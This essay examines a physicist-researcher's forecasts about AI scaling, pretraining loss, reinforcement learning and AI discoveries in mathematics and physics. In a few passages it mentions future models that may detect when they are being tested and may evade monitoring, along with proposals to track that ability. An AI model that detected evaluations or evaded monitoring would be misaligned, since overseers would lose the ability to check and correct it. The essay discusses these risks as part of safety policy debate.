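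*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses one obstacle to such an explosion, which is that some better methods pay off only in large training runs. In an example with invented numbers, a design might save 10% at a small scale but make training four times more efficient at a scale 100,000 times larger. Past software progress would then have depended partly on hardware growth, and progress would slow if hardware stopped growing. Davidson accepts this but expects the effect to be small, because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, which is too short a time for hardware to grow much. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

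### The five-year forecast and the record so far

In spring 2024 the podcast's hosts asked Roberts what he expected over the next five years. "I imagine within the next five years, we'll see that scaling will terminate," he said. He thought it might end in a kind of utopia where money no longer matters, or that researchers might find they need many new ideas, perhaps after another AI winter, a period when interest and funding collapse. He warned twice that such speculation is risky. The forecast is loose because it covers both success and disappointment, and he doesn't define what would count as termination.

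OpenAI has since released data that bear on it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by the company's chief scientist, gives the log-perplexity, or loss, of OpenAI's base models after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analyses these figures. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Two straight lines fit the data well. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

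At the end of 2025, this record would have looked like early support for Roberts. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out. The 2026 models then broke this pattern, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took them as confirmation that pretraining still has room to improve.

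Under the basic scaling law, if computing power grows steadily and methods stay the same, the loss should fall by less each year. So the sudden drop means that OpenAI's computing power jumped, its methods improved, or the measurement changed. We can't tell which from the published chart, because it plots the loss against dates. Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against the computing power used in training.

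One explanation for the acceleration combines more computing power with better methods. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and a reserve of unused computing power all at once. If gw is right, much of the acceleration is catching up and won't last at the same rate. Better methods seem to have mattered more at Anthropic. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each in training, and often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. He added that people tend to overestimate how much computing power the models used.

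The measurement has its own weaknesses. OpenAI admits that the held-out sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. The sample is also all code, so a model trained on a larger share of code could score better without improving at anything else. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that these effects explain the whole drop.

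The forecast runs until spring 2029, so it remains open. If termination means that the loss stops falling, events in 2026 count against the forecast. If it means that developers can no longer afford larger training runs, OpenAI's record provides almost no evidence either way.

### Loss and ability

Roberts's other statement from that interview, that it is hard to translate loss into actual capabilities, has held up much better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared pretraining loss with an index of general ability, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

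| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different abilities, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but is not the most able. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, with index scores of 130, 133 and 140. On a separate index from the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's best score rose from about 147 in April 2025 to 155 in December, while the loss of its base models barely changed.

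Most of this gap exists because the loss describes a model before reinforcement learning and the index describes it afterwards. Roberts's narrower question in 2024 was what it would feel like to talk to the next, larger model, given only a forecast of its loss. When the chart came out, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Raschka, however, found it fascinating how well the measure still tracks the performance people perceive. The loss seems to be a fair guide to the order in which base models improve, but a poor guide to what each will be able to do.

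### Pachocki's proposed limits

Pachocki published the data to support a policy proposal. He expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens, but he says he doesn't know what those abilities will be. He also expects such models to be harder to audit and to detect more often when they are being tested. He therefore wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki is Roberts's colleague, but his proposal is not evidence of what Roberts thinks.

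The main difficulty, as the figures for o1 and o3 show, is that a limit on pretraining loss would not restrict reinforcement learning. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but warned that such a limit could push developers towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. He would combine several measures, including a model's ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

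Differences in how companies split text into tokens also complicate comparisons of their losses. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If the total loss on a passage is 100, the average loss per token is 2 when the passage is split into 50 tokens and 1 when it is split into 100, although the prediction is equally good. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy.

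In a comment on the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that a developer could deliberately worsen a model's perplexity while hardly affecting the abilities that matter. He would rather cap computing power. He argued that companies would keep accumulating better methods under a limit on loss, and anyone who stole them could ignore the limit.

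## What does he expect from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning?

Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI made its models far more capable with almost no change in pretraining loss, largely through the kind of training Roberts now studies. When he joined OpenAI, he already thought that more computing power would not be enough. On the 2024 podcast, Sequoia Capital's hosts mentioned an estimate by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that AI systems at the time were 100,000 to a million times less efficient than biological brains. Roberts replied that developers could simply keep enlarging GPT-2 until the money ran out, and that it was an open question where this would lead. He thought AI would need "non-trivial ideas" to learn as efficiently as people do.

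### The Bitter Lesson

The classic statement of the opposite view is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back at computer chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In each field, researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped for a while, but general methods, search and learning, eventually did better and kept improving as computers got faster. Roberts summarized the essay as saying that ideas aren't important and scaling always beats them, though he acknowledged that it makes other points.

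He objected on historical grounds that somebody had to think of the artificial neuron, and of the first networks that learned, before there was anything to enlarge. Many ideas from the 1980s and 1990s were sound, but nobody then had the machines to try them at scale. The transformer succeeded partly because it suited the chips of its time. Other designs might have worked as well in principle but could not reach the same size in practice. Roberts thought opinion swings back and forth because researchers look for ideas when they are stuck, but once someone removes the bottleneck, results arrive so quickly that scale seems to be all that matters. He called the relationship between ideas and scale "more of a synergy".

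Roberts is closer to Sutton than his summary suggests. Sutton criticized ideas that write human knowledge into a program, and the transformer is an idea for using more computation, which Sutton recommends. Sutton has also become a critic of language models. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), the host takes his position to be that these models can't learn on the job, so they will need a new architecture however large they become. Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. They want to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, and they call synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Roberts and Sutton both put their hopes in reinforcement learning, but OpenAI applies it to a model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing, while Sutton wants to do without a special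 training phase.

### From a minute of thought to eight years

In a 2025 talk, a year after the podcast, Roberts presented a new idea to scale up. He began with o1, which improved with both more reinforcement learning and more time to think. He then showed o3, a stronger successor, answering a question in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles. The question was on a sheet of paper with a Feynman diagram, a drawing that stands for a calculation. The model zoomed in on the picture, tried several steps and reached the right answer in about a minute. A colleague had asked Roberts to check the answer before OpenAI published it. The check took him about three hours, even though four textbooks he owned contained the calculation, because he had to follow every step and get all the minus signs right.

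Roberts then imagined giving Albert Einstein a question from a general relativity final exam in 1907, before Einstein had started work on the theory. GPT-4.5 had made up the question, which was about black holes. It couldn't answer the question, but o3 could. Roberts said Einstein would have answered it too, but only after about eight years, because he would first have had to discover general relativity. According to Roger's Note's translation, Roberts wanted models to go beyond reproducing textbook calculations and make major contributions to science.

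Roberts proposed doing far more reinforcement learning. He showed a chart, which he called schematic, in which all of GPT-4o's training computation went into pretraining, o1 added a little reinforcement learning and o3 perhaps a little more. In the more distant future, reinforcement learning would dwarf the rest. He presented this as a contrarian view and illustrated it with a well-known slide by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which pretraining is a large cake and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. Roberts said he wanted to keep the cake the same size and crush it with a giant cherry. The sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 suggests that the company also kept improving pretraining.

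The business plan he described was to raise $500 billion, put up buildings full of computers in Abilene, Texas, train models, earn revenue and build more. This fits his view that new ideas and scaling alternate, although in 2024 he had emphasized ideas. Reasoning models were the new idea, and in 2025 OpenAI was finding out how far it could scale them. He did not mention the gap in data efficiency, which he had given as his reason for wanting new ideas.

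### The arithmetic behind nine years

The talk's title comes from a calculation near the end. Roberts showed a chart on which the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every seven months, and put the current length at about an hour. He didn't name the chart's source, but both figures match those METR had published that March. Eight years is about 70,000 hours, which is about sixteen doublings from one hour. Sixteen doublings take 112 months, or a little over nine years, so the line reaches Einstein's eight years in September 2034.

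Roberts counted every hour in the eight years, but METR measures a task by the working time a skilled person needs for it. A fairer figure would be about 16,000 hours, which takes only fourteen doublings. This correction matters much less than how fast the doublings happen.

| Length of the discovery | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years, day and night (16 doublings) | September 2034 | January 2030 |
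| 8 years of working hours (14 doublings) | July 2033 | June 2029 |

So far, progress has been faster than the line. The line reaches tasks of about six and a half hours in December 2026, but by then the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026 METR estimated, from Anthropic's internal data, that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If that pace lasts and holds for other companies, the estimate of nine years is too long.

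But the forecast also depends on what METR's chart measures, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Most of the tasks are software work with a clear test of success. Einstein chose his own problem, and nobody could have written a test for the answer in 1907. He also had to learn new mathematics, with help from his friend Marcel Grossmann. A model could become reliable at very long programming projects and still be unable to choose a research question worth eight years of work.

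The talk also shifts from how long a model thinks to how long a person would need, and o3's one minute against Roberts's three hours shows how much the two can differ. The extrapolation concerns human time, so it doesn't require any model to think for eight years. Many copies could also share the work. Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), an interview with OpenAI's chief executive, covers the use of test-time compute to run massive swarms of agents.

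### How much can a model learn from one reward?

A common objection to Roberts's plan is that reinforcement learning gets very little information from each unit of computing power. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then learning whether it succeeded supplies on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is at most one bit, when p is one half. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, it is 0.08 bits. Each attempt may run to 10,000 tokens. In pretraining, 10,000 tokens of text at a log-perplexity of 2.3 supply about 33,000 bits. Longer reasoning makes the comparison worse, because a model that writes a hundred times as much per attempt gets a hundred times fewer rewards for the same number of tokens.

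Reinforcement learning has nevertheless worked better than many people in the industry expected. *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) brought together John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten. Millidge's explanation, according to a Chinese news report of the discussion (张, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*), is that a model learning to imitate worked solutions has to match every token, most of which are noise, whereas the reward in reinforcement learning is a single bit about the thing that matters. He added that developers now train models on large amounts of synthetic reasoning before reinforcement learning begins, which gets them about 80% of the way to the final result.

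Millidge's first point answers much of the objection, since 33,000 bits are worth little if most of them record an author's choice of words. His second point partly supports the objection, because it implies that reinforcement learning refines abilities that mostly come from elsewhere. O'Neill similarly observed that when companies keep updating a model after release, reinforcement learning changes its weights very little, so the model keeps its older skills but takes in little new knowledge. If this also holds for large training runs, reinforcement learning will continue to depend on good pretraining.

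A second objection is that skills learned on checkable tasks may not carry over to other work. Schulman noted that after reinforcement learning, models keep reusing the same themes and character names when they write fiction. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki talked about extending the method from easily verified subjects to longer tasks, so OpenAI was still working on the problem a year after Roberts's talk.

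In the talk, Roberts responded to a version of this objection from Patel, who had remarked that the models seemed like idiot savants, brilliant at some things but not discovering anything like general relativity. Roberts offered two possible reasons. People might be asking the models the wrong kind of question, since in research, framing the question often matters more than the process or the answer. Or OpenAI might have trained them on too many competition math problems, whose answers are whole numbers. He then said that in practice OpenAI would scale up further, and that the result would be great.

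This reply is weak because neither of his reasons is a shortage of computing power. If the trouble comes from training on competition problems, ten times as many of them won't fix it, and someone has to find a way to reward models for asking good questions. O'Neill made the same distinction in 2026 between research with a measurable goal, which AI can automate, and open-ended science, where nobody can state the goal beforehand. His example of open-ended science was OpenAI's decision, which no optimization process had led to, to train models to predict text while DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games.

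### Mathematics before physics

On the 2024 podcast, Roberts predicted that mathematics would be easier for AI than physics. He thought proofs resembled games, and he pointed out that mathematicians don't need a laboratory. He expected biology to be harder still, since a self-sufficient AI biologist would need robots or people to carry out its experiments.

In physics, he said, the hard part is deciding which model to study and whether it captures the thing physicists care about. Once they have set up a problem correctly, trained people can usually work out how to analyse it. He gave the example "What is quantum gravity?" and doubted that anyone could simply tell a language model to start generating tokens on that. The useful training data might be blackboard conversations, stray emails and scratch work, which nobody collects the way people collect proofs.

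The mathematical half of the forecast has come true faster than almost anyone expected. The Decoder reported that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The following month Roberts gave Turck an interview, which his website, danintheory, lists as *Why AI Can Now Make Discoveries*. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November. One of the podcast's hosts had mentioned that problem in 2024 as OpenAI researcher Noam Brown's favourite example of what longer thinking might achieve.

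AI models have also produced results in physics. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a preprint, written with physicists from Princeton, Vanderbilt, Cambridge and Harvard, about scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a given way. GPT-5.2 proposed a formula for certain amplitudes of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and an internal OpenAI model later proved it. The result was new knowledge about an existing theory.

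The work of Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist at Santa Barbara and a visiting scientist at OpenAI, shows the division of labour more clearly. The Standard Model describes the known particles and every force except gravity, but physicists lack a complete definition of it that doesn't treat the interactions as small corrections. One approach replaces space and time with a grid of points, called a lattice. The weak force makes this difficult because it acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles, and the natural way of placing a left-handed particle on the grid also produces an unwanted right-handed partner. Physicists had a method for removing the partner, but for more than 25 years nobody knew how to determine one remaining ingredient, a phase, for the full theory. Craig chose the problem and had a strategy, but he couldn't prove that it worked in every case. GPT-6 Astra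 took the lead on the detailed proof, according to Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026). The proof is the part of the work that most resembles a game. OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, which Craig wrote, calls the result a candidate definition.

In October OpenAI had gone further, with AI-generated manuscripts on the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force, and on completions of the Standard Model. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and reports that the company asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them. A critic whom theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mathstodon, a social network popular with mathematicians, replied that the unified construction has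 nothing to do with the Standard Model. It contains no Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass, and nothing about spontaneous symmetry breaking, the process that makes the weak force unlike electromagnetism. The critic disputes that OpenAI's model constructed the right theory, and a flawless proof wouldn't settle that. Two years earlier, Roberts had also described finding the right theory as the hard part of physics.

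Yam News reported that the Yang–Mills mass gap, the one physics-related problem he named on the podcast, was still open in late November 2026. The problem is to prove that the lightest particle in a theory like that of the strong force must have a mass above zero. But this is a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, so it is a poor test of his forecast, and most of the year's successes in physics were also proofs or formulas within known theories. A list of results from 2026 would also favour mathematics even if the models were equally good at both, because OpenAI can recognize a correct proof and announce it within weeks, whereas a new physical theory may wait years for an experiment.
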